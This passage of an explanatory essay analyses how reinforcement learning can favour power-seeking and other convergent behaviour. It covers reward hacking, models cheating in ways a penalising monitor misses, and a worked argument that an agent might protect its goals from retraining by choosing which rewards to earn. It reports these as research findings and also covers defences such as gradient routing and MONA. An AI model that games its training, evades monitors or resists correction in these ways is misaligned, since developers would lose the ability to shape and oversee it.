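General usefulness can partly make up for rarity. For example, suppose a model trains in rotation on ten kinds of work. Acquiring a certain tool raises the return by 8 per cent in all ten, while an invoice trick raises it by 8 per cent in only one. Each behaviour starts in 1 per cent of attempts. If strengthening tool acquisition in one kind of work strengthens it equally in the other nine, about half of all attempts acquire the tool after 60 rounds of proportional reweighting. The invoice trick helps in only six of those rounds and reaches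 1.6 per cent.

*Physics of RL* studies a related case using a toy model of reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to score well. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is initially rare, but the lower its initial probability, the more diverse the training tasks must be. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that updates must carry over from one environment to another for this to happen. Otherwise, the model in the rotation example would have to learn tool acquisition ten times, and the share in each kind of work would be only 1.6 per cent after the same 60 rounds.

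Training on varied tasks may repeatedly reward convergent actions because they help with so many goals. This is probably the best reason to expect selection to favour them in particular. But the tasks have to make the action possible, the score has to include its benefits, and the network has to represent the different instances as the same kind of action. For example, a model trained to give single answers to mathematics problems has no opportunity to acquire resources, however varied the problems are.

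### What an update strengthens

The covariance rule rests on the assumption that whatever scored well becomes more common. But training updates a network's parameters, and the update may affect a behaviour other than the one that caused the score. For example, when the Rainbow agent was frozen in the off-switch grid, its estimate for the wrong move fell.

Researchers can exploit this gap. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) trained models on tasks with flawed reward functions, so that cheating scored well. A monitor flagged suspicious attempts, though it made systematic errors. For flagged attempts, Cloud let training updates change only a separate set of added parameters, which were later removed. The unintended behaviour declined or stopped, and the models kept most of their improvement on the intended tasks. Cheating attempts still scored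 highly throughout training, but the method changed where the network stored their effect.

Cloud compares this with the more obvious remedy of penalising flagged attempts, which led models to cheat in ways the monitor missed. In the tool example, a penalty of more than 0.8 makes acquiring the tool score worse than ordinary work, so it becomes less common. But if the monitor always misses one way of acquiring it, attempts that use that method still score 10.8 and continue to spread. So even if developers penalise the power-seeking they see, training may still favour kinds they don't see.

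According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), when a behaviour is well rewarded, the model gets better at it and the motivation behind it grows stronger at the expense of other motivations. Some training methods try to direct this second effect by giving the model a harmless reason for the same behaviour, but Puria says researchers can't yet tell in advance whether training will strengthen the intended reason. Two training runs could therefore produce models that acquire tools equally often but from different motivations.

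### Traits that spread by association

A trait can become more common without improving the score. Suppose half of an agent's attempts include a check of the finished work and score 12, while the other half score 10. The agent keeps a spare copy of its login details in 30 per cent of the attempts with a check and 10 per cent of those without, and keeping the copy doesn't affect the score. One round of reweighting attempts in proportion to their scores makes attempts with a check more common, which raises the overall share that keep a copy from 20 per cent to about 20.9 per cent.

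In this example the share can't go above 30 per cent. Once every attempt includes a check, keeping the copy is no longer correlated with a higher score, so selection on it stops. The same mechanism can make a useful action less common. If agents that acquired the tool also happened to work carelessly, and lost more than 0.8 of return through carelessness, tool acquisition would decline even though the tool helped.

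Animal breeders have long known such effects. Soubki and colleagues cite the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who from 1959 bred silver foxes for tameness alone and within a few generations also got floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The standard equation for two traits separates the direct effect from the indirect one. In the notation of LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, the response of the first trait is

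R₁ = V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂

Here β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of selection on the first and second traits, V₁ is the heritable variance of the first, and V₁₂ is the heritable covariance between the two. If the first trait has no effect on survival or reproduction, β₁ is 0, but the trait still changes whenever V₁₂ and β₂ are both nonzero.

Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and tested it first in a simulation small enough to compute exactly. The simulation has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action has a hidden quality that determines its chance of a reward. Each action also either has or lacks a trait that does not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common this trait was among high-quality actions. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was associated with high quality and declined when it was associated with low quality, although the reward function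 was the same in every run. When no action had the trait, its frequency could not change.

In a neural network, two behaviours can be associated without ever appearing in the same output, because they depend on some of the same parameters. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a student model that receives only a score from a judge for each of its outputs. To a first approximation, one GRPO step changes the student's preference for some unrelated answer by the sum, over its outputs, of

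advantage × k

where k measures how far a change in the model that increases the preference also makes that output more probable. The relation works in both directions, so strengthening an output with a positive k strengthens the preference too. If one judge gives slightly higher scores than another to outputs with positive k, its student moves further towards the preference. No output has to express it.

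This loosens the condition that a behaviour must already occur. Under pure reweighting, a behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero, but in a network, an update on one behaviour can raise the probability of another that training has never sampled. The effect can be broad. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, including honesty and corrigibility (openness to correction), into a realistic reinforcement learning set-up. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including ones for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health.

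Openness to correction is roughly the opposite of protecting one's goals from change, so association can make convergent behaviour less common as well as more common. The effect in a given model has to be measured.

The spread of a trait is poor evidence that the trait is useful. The covariance between keeping the login details and the score is the same whether keeping them raises the score or only accompanies a check that raises it. Biologists often try to distinguish these cases by regression, estimating the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The method goes back to a 1983 paper by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, and Svensson (2023) reviews its influence and the philosophical, methodological and statistical criticisms of it. With an AI agent, researchers can test this more directly by preventing the action in some attempts, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing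 whether the score falls.

### Measuring selection in language models

Most arguments about what reinforcement learning favours have been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make some traits more common. Its contributors, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report verifying the framework empirically across several training pipelines and models. They aim to help developers identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait and address it.

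Measuring the total change in a trait is not enough to explain why it changed. A model might start collecting access rights during training because access improves its score, because access goes with some other good habit, or because updates from unrelated tasks affect the same parameters. Each cause would call for a different remedy. Removing the benefit of access would work only in the first case.

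Soubki and colleagues measured the total change in two small language models. Their version of the equation doesn't use the reward directly. For each output they compute a weight ω, which is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If s is the amount of the trait in an output, the average level T changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, which raises T if the update makes outputs with more of the trait more probable. It doesn't need to be divided by the mean of ω, because that mean is always 1. The second term, transmission, covers changes in how much of the trait the same output has. This term is zero for traits visible in the output, such as whether an answer matches a hint, but it may not be zero for traits inside the network, since an update can change how the network represents a concept.

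The first model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. In different runs the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a control run had no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each. The researchers measured how much wrong suggestions influenced the model on 512 test questions by comparing how often it chose a particular wrong answer when that answer was suggested and when a different one was.

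Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or when there were no hints, the effect was close to zero. The estimate from the equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 on average in every condition.

The example question in the paper has four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a blind guess. A model that can't do the sum can double its chance of earning reward by following a hint that is right half the time. The experiment therefore illustrates direct selection better than hitchhiking, because following hints was itself useful in training, though nobody had chosen to reward it. The trait persisted in tests where every hint was wrong.

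The second experiment tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while the model learned to solve arithmetic word problems. A sparse autoencoder had divided the activity in the model's twelfth layer into 32,768 features. Soubki and colleagues followed 15 of them: the five most strongly correlated with reward before training, the five most strongly correlated with failure, and five with almost no relation to either. They let training change only the layers after the twelfth, which kept the transmission term at zero. Features correlated with reward generally became more active and those correlated with failure less active, while the neutral ones changed little. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's answers continued to improve after that.

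Across three runs, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, but this shows only that a limited sample of outputs gives a good estimate. The equation itself has to hold exactly, because the weights ω come from comparing the model before and after each update. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting, not as a forecast of where training will lead. The result about direction is more informative, because the researchers measured the features' relation to reward before training began, and it indicated which features would rise.

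Neither experiment tested a trait known to be instrumentally convergent. Following a hint helps only where hints are reliable, and the 15 features had no labels, so what they represent is unknown. The models were also small, the runs were short, and none of the tasks offered resources to acquire or a shutdown to avoid. Researchers could apply the same measurements to an agent that can acquire a tool by recording how often it does so, computing the weight of each attempt after every update, and comparing runs in which the tool helps with runs in which it doesn't.

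## What makes selection local or global

Whether acquiring the tool goes together with a high score depends on which results the score includes. People often describe this difference by calling selection local or global, but the words have no fixed usage. In textbooks on search, an algorithm is local if it improves one candidate by small changes. Abram Demski (2019) notes in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that he uses the words differently. He applies them to credit assignment, which means turning feedback into improvements in a strategy. It is local if individual pieces of the strategy receive credit, and global if the strategy succeeds or fails as a whole. The words can also refer to time, in which case a local result comes soon after the action.

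These uses answer three separate questions:

- How far in time do results count towards the score?
- Does training strengthen a whole policy or a part of one?
- Does the search move by small parameter changes or by comparing whole candidates?

The terms "local selection" and "global selection" are clearest when they refer only to the period over which results count and the unit that training strengthens. Selection is local if it scores a behaviour by nearby results, such as those within one step, example or episode. It is global if it scores a whole agent by everything that follows from its behaviour, across episodes or in competition with other agents. Many methods fall in between. Improving a model by many small changes to its parameters is local search, whether the selection is local or global.

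Local search and local selection can occur separately. Most mutations are small, so biological evolution searches locally, but it selects whole organisms over many generations. A programmer could instead search globally and select locally, by generating a million random networks and keeping the one that received the most reward on its first step. Gradient descent on the return of a year-long episode would still make small changes to the network's parameters. So gradient descent's local search doesn't show that it favours only actions that bring reward soon.

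Demski illustrates the choice of unit with a debate about systems made of many small rules, which the computer scientist John Holland began to study in the 1970s. In Holland's approach, rules that produced good outputs received a kind of money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. A rule for fetching a tool could therefore have earned money from the work that followed. But so could parasitic rules, which activated useful rules without contributing anything. A rival school evolved whole sets of rules and judged each set by its overall performance. Demski compares Holland's approach to a company promoting its best employees, and the rival approach to customers choosing between companies.

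In his view, modern methods have made the debate obsolete. Backpropagation, which calculates the slope for each parameter in gradient descent, turns one overall score into a separate adjustment for every part of the network. Each part can therefore receive credit for results the whole network produced much later.

### How many later rewards count

Another of Demski's posts, *Defining Myopia*, describes a horizon by how much each decision should value each reward. Let w(n, i) be the weight of the reward at step i in the score of the decision at step n. Some of the possibilities are

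- the immediate reward only: w(n, i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise
- the whole episode: w(n, i) = 1 if both steps are in the same episode, and 0 otherwise
- exponential discounting: w(n, i) = γ^(i−n) for rewards from step n onwards

Demski calls the first of these absolute myopia.

Acquiring the tool on step 1 costs 1 on that step and gains 0.2 on each of the nine later steps. Its advantage over ordinary work is therefore

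−w(1, 1) + 0.2 × [w(1, 2) + w(1, 3) + … + w(1, 10)]

This gives the familiar −1 if only the immediate reward counts, and 0.8 for the whole episode without discounting. With discounting it is

−1 + 0.2(γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)

This comes to about 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and about −0.3 at γ = 0.8. The two choices score equally when the sum in brackets is 5, which happens at γ ≈ 0.88. So a fairly small change in one training setting can make training disfavour a behaviour it would otherwise favour.

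A longer episode doesn't always make the tool worthwhile. At γ = 0.8 the sum in brackets cannot exceed 4, so the tool would cause a net loss of at least 0.2 even if the work never ended. In an endless episode the threshold is γ = 5/6, or about 0.83. *Partial Agency*, also by Demski (2019), describes discounting as a soft episode boundary, because rewards far enough in the future count for so little that they may as well belong to a different episode.

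The timing of the action matters too. Without discounting, acquiring the tool on step k of the ten changes the return by 0.2(10 − k) − 1. This change is positive on the first four steps, zero on the fifth and negative from the sixth onwards. An agent could therefore learn from the same training process to acquire tools at the start of a job but not near the end.

### Where an episode ends

Suppose the agent acquires the tool on the last step and keeps it for the next episode. The first episode then returns 9 instead of 10, and the second returns 12 instead of 10. The action loses 1 over the first episode alone but gains 1 over both episodes together.

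If training scores each episode separately, the extra 2 points do not reinforce the action that caused them. They are credited to the agent's actions in the second episode, and may not reinforce even those. Under GRPO, if every attempt at the second episode starts with the tool and scores 12, all the advantages are zero.

It can be hard to tell which results of an action affect training. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. An intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to optimize results. It can't be longer than the training run. If a run lasted from January to July, no update could have depended on what an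 action led to in August.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode doesn't have to match a single transcript. If developers train a model to report its own cheating and reward the report separately, the report is a separate episode, even though it follows directly from the work. If several transcripts contribute to one reward, they form one episode. In the tool example, scoring the finished project instead of scoring the two jobs separately would turn the loss of 1 into a gain of 1.

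Carlsmith gives an example where the name "episode" could mislead. Each day, an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. Simple policy-gradient methods, which make actions more probable in proportion to the return that follows them, train the agent to take the point. If the previous day's agent gave, taking yields 11 points and giving yields 10. Otherwise, taking yields 1 and giving yields 0. Taking is better by 1 in both cases, and the update does not credit the previous day's decision to give for the 10 points received today.

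Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, sometimes learns to give instead of taking the point. Krueger and colleagues found this in 2020, in experiments that Carlsmith describes, even though they had set the discount factor to zero so that the method would ignore rewards on later days. An agent that has been giving for a while usually starts the day with 10 points from the previous day's gift. The method credits those points to today's gift, so its estimate for giving is high. If the agent took the point mainly on days that didn't follow a gift, its estimate for taking is low. The effect required particular settings, and in the results that Carlsmith reproduces, three of the five agents learned to take the point while two gave almost 90 per cent of the time. Still, a discount factor of zero did not guarantee that an agent would learn to maximise only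 the current day's reward.

The score can also depend on an evaluator's forecast of later results. An evaluator who expects the tool to be useful might give the agent a bonus for acquiring it. Any bonus above 1 would make acquiring it the better-scoring first step, even if no later reward counted. Carlsmith leaves such forecasts out of his definition of the incentivized episode, but notes that they are one way to train a model with long-term aims using fairly short episodes. So scoring each step separately doesn't necessarily disfavour convergent actions if people judge each step by how promising it looks.

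*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes two kinds of convergent goal that fall on different sides of this boundary. Gathering resources within a coding task can help cause the reward, so training can directly strengthen it. Training can't directly strengthen the pursuit of long-term power in this way, because a model can have such power only after it has survived training and been deployed.

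### Where the main methods fall

The table gives the usual form of each method. The details of a particular training run can change any of the entries.

| Method | Results that count | What selection strengthens | How the search moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The error on one example | Parts of one network | Small parameter changes |
| Scoring by the step | The immediate reward | Parts of one network | Small parameter changes |
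| Reinforcement learning scored by the episode | The return of the episode | Parts of one network | Small parameter changes |
| Temporal-difference learning | The next reward plus an estimate of later ones | Estimates for particular states or actions | Small changes to the estimates |
| Population-based training | Performance over a period that may span many episodes | Whole copies of a learner | Comparing copies, usually with small changes inside each |
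| Biological evolution | Surviving descendants, with no fixed end point | Whole organisms, and through them their genes | Mostly small mutations, with competition between organisms |
| Developers choosing a model | Test results, users' reactions, sales | Whole models | Comparing finished candidates |

Supervised learning is about as local as selection gets. According to *Partial Agency*, it evaluates a model on one example at a time, whereas reinforcement learning explicitly tracks how useful a strategy is over time. If a network could make the next example easier by answering the current one slightly worse, supervised training would penalise that behaviour for the worse answer and would not specifically reward it for the later gain.

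A language model in pre-training predicts one word at a time, but the network's internal work on an early word is also available when it predicts later words in the same text, and the training updates reflect this. Treating each word as a separate example would miss this connection. Carlsmith therefore warns against assuming that training never pushes a language model to prepare for anything beyond the next word.

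Reinforcement learning scored by the episode can assign credit to individual actions more or less precisely. In the basic policy-gradient method that Redwood Research describes, each action receives credit for the discounted rewards that come after it. Without discounting, acquiring the tool on the first step gets 10.8, and the last step of work gets only 1.2. With language models, the standard practice is to give one reward at the end, so without discounting every action in the episode gets the same 10.8, including useless ones. This makes learning much noisier, but Demski explains that it can still work because useless actions also turn up in episodes that go badly. Over many episodes, the errors tend to cancel and the helpful actions end up with more credit.

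This averaging requires the agent to face the same kind of situation repeatedly. Demski argues that methods without a model of the world need either separate episodes or an environment that keeps returning to similar states. Neither condition holds very reliably in real life. Such a method can learn almost nothing from an action that the agent can try only once and whose benefits take decades to arrive, even if the discount factor is 1.

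Temporal-difference learning scores an action before the episode ends by adding the action's immediate reward to the current estimate of the new state's value. It then uses later experience to correct the estimate. Once the estimates are accurate, acquiring the tool scores 0 + 10.8 and working scores 1 + 9, so the scores reflect reward from the whole episode.

Before that, the method can behave as if its horizon were much shorter. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that the agent tries both options equally often, and that each visit to a step replaces its estimate with the reward received plus the existing estimate for the next step. After k visits, for k up to nine, the estimated value of being at step 2 is 1.2k with the tool and k without it. Acquiring the tool therefore scores 1.2k, and working scores 1 + k. Working looks better for the first four visits, the two are equal at the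 fifth, and acquiring the tool looks better from the sixth. An agent that stopped experimenting after three visits would never learn that the tool was worth having.

In population-based training, developers train several copies of a learner at once and replace the worst with altered copies of the best. Carlsmith describes a deliberately unrealistic version in which a thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, an ordinary learning algorithm updates them as they play, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the final game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, there would be at least some selection pressure to do so.

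The same arrangement would reward an agent for acquiring the tool at the end of episode 99. The developers would see a score of 12 in episode 100 and disregard what the agent gave up in episode 99. Meanwhile, the ordinary updates inside each agent would discourage the behaviour. If they followed the proportional rule, each round would multiply the ratio of tool-acquiring attempts to other attempts by 9/10. A behaviour that started in half of all attempts would remain in about 3 out of 100,000 after 100 rounds, leaving the developers hardly any instances of it to select when they compared agents. Carlsmith likewise expects that outer loops of this kind may exert much weaker pressure than the inner updates. The outer loops would have more effect if the developers compared agents more often, or if the inner updates did not affect the behaviour.

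Biological evolution also combines a slow outer process with fast inner ones. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death, bankruptcy and reproductive success as slow but accurate tests that keep faster forms of learning in check. A person's brain learns from pain, hunger and praise within seconds, and evolution plays no part while it does so. Evolution's horizon is hard to define. Demski points out that we can't treat a lifetime as an episode and simply count the offspring, because raising children or grandchildren well can mean having fewer of them.

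Judging a whole agent by its final result makes credit assignment very slow. The essay gives the example of running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That one result reflects millions of decisions about staff, premises and advertising, and the only general remedy is to compare many businesses. Good features must also pass to the next generation. Companies vary and fail, but according to the essay they can't copy themselves reliably, which is why the best-run company of 50 years ago doesn't have descendants in every industry. AI systems meet this condition easily, since anyone with a model's parameters can copy it exactly.

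Developers also select between whole candidates when they choose which model to keep. Carlsmith counts researchers trying several learning algorithms and keeping the one that works best as an example, but he considers such pressures generally weak enough to ignore next to gradient descent. *The behavioral selection model* gives developers' choices more weight. Companies test models before releasing them, often with measures not used in training, and a model that earned the highest reward may fail those tests.

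Both views are reasonable because they concern different effects. Choosing one of eight finished models provides at most three bits of information, far too little to build a complicated behaviour from nothing. But it can determine which of eight existing behaviours is deployed, and gradient descent may not have favoured any of them. Unlike an update during training, the choice can also depend on events months after training.

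Selection may continue after release, acting on what copies of a model write as well as on the model itself. *The behavioral selection model* considers a shared memory that every running copy of an AI can read and add to. Notes that lead copies to preserve or repeat them would become more common, even if the model's parameters never changed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) predicts that such cultural processes will explain much of AI systems' motivation once the systems can work coherently for long enough, but notes that current systems tend to lose coherence over very long stretches of work.

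### Whole policies or their parts

*The behavioral selection model* treats a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, as the unit of selection. One example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to reach for rubbish when it sees some nearby. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training gives that circuit more influence, whether the rest of the policy is good or bad. In principle, researchers could measure this influence by disabling the circuit and seeing how much the probabilities of the robot's actions changed.

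Selection on whole policies and selection on their parts lead to opposite predictions about an agent that wants to protect its goals. The disagreement came up in the discussion of Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that trained agents will not, in general, be trying to get reward. Turner describes reward as strengthening the computations that led to it. One participant suggested that an agent that cared about its task and understood its own training might deliberately avoid situations that rewarded something other than doing the task. Similarly, people avoid highly addictive drugs because they know the experience would be rewarding and would change what they want.

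Another participant saw a conflict with Hubinger and colleagues' account of learned goals. An agent might like raspberries and know that training will reward it highly for picking blueberries. On the first account, it protects its liking for raspberries by avoiding blueberries, so that it won't come to want them. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, it protects the same goal by picking blueberries, because training would change an agent that scored badly, and it might lose its liking for raspberries.

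The participants traced the difference to what selection acts on. Suppose half of 100 episodes offer only raspberries, worth 1 point each, and the other half offer only blueberries, worth 2. A policy that picks everything earns 150 points in total, and one that picks only raspberries earns 50. If the two compete as whole policies and spread in proportion to their scores, the ratio of the first to the second triples every round. An agent that wants a policy favouring raspberries to remain common should therefore pick blueberries as well. To survive, a policy has to score well in every kind of episode, including those whose outcomes don't matter to its goals.

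Now suppose there is only one network, and each point of reward strengthens the tendency that earned it by one unit. If the network picks everything, its raspberry tendency gains 50 units and its blueberry tendency gains 100. If it refuses blueberries, its raspberry tendency still gains 50 units and its blueberry tendency gains none. The network then earns a third as much reward, but its raspberry tendency stays dominant. An agent under selection among parts can therefore preserve its values by earning reward only from actions that express them.

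Selection among parts doesn't favour refusing to pick blueberries, which earns 0 where picking would have earned 2. If the agent sometimes picks them by accident, training will reinforce picking and make it more common. Refusal can last only if these accidents are so rare that training has almost no picking to reward. The agent must also be able to avoid situations where it could pick blueberries. Another critic in the same discussion pointed out that a model trained on human ratings may almost always be able to score slightly higher by working out what the rater wants to see, in which case it would face a similar temptation in nearly every episode.

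Rewarding an agent for picking a blueberry may strengthen the whole train of thought that led to the action, whereas the simple picture of two tendencies assumes that it strengthens a liking for blueberries. If the agent picked the blueberry because it reasoned that a good score would protect its raspberry goal, the reward could strengthen both that reasoning and the goal. One participant asked when to expect each result. The reply was that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind updates at the end of each episode, which resemble evolution, while the drug comparison assumed an agent that keeps learning as it acts, more like a person.

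The timing of updates probably isn't the whole answer, because an update at the end of an episode still adjusts parts of a single network and doesn't compare rival policies. The way the network produces its behaviour seems to matter more. If separate habits handle raspberries and blueberries, rewarding one needn't strengthen the other. *Partial Agency* describes the opposite extreme, in which one planning process inside the network produces all the successful behaviour. Every update then acts on that process, since there are no independent habits to reinforce. Selection among parts would then have much the same effect as selection among whole policies.

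One participant proposed using the difference between local and global selection as a test, though they called the idea hare-brained. Developers would use some episodes to compare whole policies and others to update parts of a policy, and would label each episode accordingly. A model that consistently scored higher on the episodes labelled as comparing whole policies would probably be reasoning about how training affected it. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, since the model might not believe the labels or might have no goal to protect.

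## What selection by immediate results favours

An agent acquires the better tool less often when each step is scored only by its own reward. But the tool still raises the rewards on later steps, and training responds to those rewards too. Whether this can keep the agent acquiring the tool depends on which parts of the network the later updates strengthen.

### Who gets the credit for a later gain

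Demski's argument in *Partial Agency* is about a network in supervised learning that could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. It runs as follows:

1. The worse answer increases the error on the first question, so the update weakens the pattern that produced it. (A pattern here is some part of the network's computation.)
2. The network answers the easy second question well, and the update strengthens whichever patterns produced that answer.
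3. Making a question easy and answering it are different jobs, so these patterns need not include the one that paid for the gain.
4. Even if that pattern also helps with the second answer, others may be able to answer just as well and take part of the credit. Demski compares them to parasites.
5. Meanwhile, patterns that answer the first question properly grow stronger and can eventually take over.

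Suppose the manipulation loses 0.1 on the first question and gains 1.0 on the second, so the network gains 0.9 overall. If 20 patterns share the credit for the later gain equally, each receives 0.05, and the pattern that lost 0.1 shrinks by 0.05. If only five patterns share the credit, each receives 0.2, and the pattern that lost 0.1 grows by 0.1. The break-even point is ten patterns. In general, a pattern that takes a loss of c to produce a later gain of G grows only if fewer than G/c patterns share the gain equally.

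Even with five patterns, the growth of the one that loses 0.1 each round may not last, because the other four receive 0.2 and lose nothing. Suppose all five start with a strength of 1, and credit is divided in proportion to strength. After 12 rounds, the losing pattern's share of the credit has fallen from a fifth to just under a tenth. From then on it receives less than it loses, so its strength shrinks.

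The condition is harder to meet for the tool. Acquiring it loses 1 at first and gains 1.8 in total later, so the pattern responsible needs more than five-ninths of the later credit. If it shared that credit equally with one other pattern, it would get back only 0.9.

Real networks don't divide neatly into patterns with separate strengths. Demski presents the argument as very rough intuition and lists whether it can be made formal as an open question. He also gives an exception: if one coherent planning process produces both answers, it gets all the credit and gains the full 0.9. Other patterns can't easily take a share, because they lack the information to exploit what the planner has set up. But the update on the first question still pushes the planner towards the better answer, so the manipulation is likely to survive only if training can't easily change it without damaging the rest of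 the planning.

### Myopic and episodic learning

In the discussion of Demski's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah offered another explanation, which is that learning algorithms treat their data points as independent samples. If an algorithm is built on the assumption that one answer can't affect the next question, its updates can't favour exploiting such an effect. In reinforcement learning, each data point is a whole episode, so the updates can't favour exploiting effects that carry over from one episode to the next.

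Demski agreed at first but later called independence a red herring, because his argument also works for methods that don't assume it. One example is an idealised Bayesian predictor, which keeps many hypotheses about a sequence and multiplies each one's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the leading hypothesis distorts its forecasts in a way that makes later data easier to predict, and the distortion reduces its weight by about 10 per cent each round (a factor of e^(−0.1)). A rival forecasts without distortion and gains just as much from the easier data. Even if the rival starts out a million times less probable, it catches up after about 139 rounds. By then the leading hypothesis is losing the influence it needs to manipulate the data.

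Demski concluded that he had conflated episodic learning with myopic learning. In an episodic setting, nothing carries over between episodes, so no strategy can span more than one. Myopic learning ignores later results even when they exist. For example, a tool acquired at the end of a job is useless if someone wipes the agent's computer before the next one. A myopic learner would ignore the tool's later benefit even if the tool stayed. It can still have a long memory, like a forecaster that uses everything that has happened so far but tries only to get the next item right.

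A flaw in credit assignment can bring back the longer-term strategy if something carries over, as happened with some of the Q-learning agents that gave points to the next day's agent. If nothing carries over, no such flaw can make a tool acquired at the end of a job worth having. Demski also describes myopia as refusing certain improvements that would leave every decision better off. The Q-learning example fits this description too, because every day's agent after the first would gain if all of them gave.

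Neither property prevents manipulation that improves the score within a single example. A forecaster scored on one forecast at a time can still do well by choosing a self-fulfilling forecast. A participant in the discussion of *Partial Agency* imagined a more extreme case in which a model learns to minimise its recorded error and eventually does so by overwriting the stored answer. Another would have been very surprised to see this, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer and training tends to find simpler goals.

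### How far next-word prediction is myopic

The 2023 post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that pre-training is myopic in one sense but not in two others. Pre-training looks clearly myopic because a language model predicts only one word at a time.

First, a model sometimes needs to think ahead to predict the next word. For example, working out how the opponent would reply helps it predict the next move in a written record of a chess game. Second, training also makes the work on early words useful for later ones, so a network with limited capacity may predict one word slightly worse to predict later ones better. The post cites evidence that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as its name appears, even though the next word is probably "is", which requires none of those facts.

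The post also describes informal experiments that blocked training from adjusting the processing of early words in this way. They compared four models trained with the block to four ordinary ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The block made little difference at the smallest size but did more harm as the models got larger. The post gives no figures and warns readers not to treat this as strong evidence.

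Pre-training is short-sighted in a third sense, which the post calls consequence-blindness. The text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next. A comment on the post illustrates this with a model that predicts two items in turn. Suppose the first item is 0 half the time, and the second is easy to predict whenever the first is 0. If the model tried to steer towards the easy case by giving 0 a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its average error on the first item (minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct item) would rise from 0.69 to 1.20. The second item would be no easier to predict, because training always continues from the real first item.

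Here there is no later gain for any pattern to share, so we don't need Demski's argument to explain why the manipulation disappears. The argument becomes relevant when text written by models enters the training data of later models, because models' outputs can then affect what models are trained to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that this will become more common, but says the effects are unclear.

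Pre-training on human text doesn't favour gathering resources or avoiding shutdown as a way to get better predictions, but it does teach a model to predict people who do such things. A model scores well for accurately describing a power-seeking character, and it may later act the same way when someone uses it as an agent.

### MONA: local selection by design

Reinforcement learning that scores whole episodes gives actions credit for later gains. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a training method that removes this credit. The method combines "myopic optimization", which scores each step separately, with "non-myopic approval", in which an overseer adds a reward for how useful the step looks for the future. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in an unwanted way through several steps, at least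 two of which work only in combination.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + the expected value of γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with a single judgement:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to base this approval on how good the action looks beforehand, without checking what follows.

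If the overseer correctly foresees the benefit of the better tool, MONA favours acquiring it, just as scoring the whole episode would. An overseer who sees no use in the tool expects later rewards to total 9 whether or not the agent acquires it. Acquiring the tool then scores 9 and working scores 10, so the agent learns to keep working.

In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these two sources of long-term behaviour "foresight via reward" and "foresight via optimization". They say that rewarding outcomes over long horizons increases the incentive for convergent instrumental subgoals, which they consider a particularly dangerous kind of reward hacking. The paper supports the general point with a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that counts towards the action's score.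 In ordinary reinforcement learning, this incentive applies to every later state and reward in the episode, whereas under MONA it applies only to the current step's result, reward and approval.

### The three experiments

The main comparisons used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. The only difference was whether later rewards also counted towards earlier steps.

The first experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to solve programming problems by first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character, and had ten times the weight of the test score. The researchers used 649 of the 1,149 problems for training and the other 500 for evaluation.

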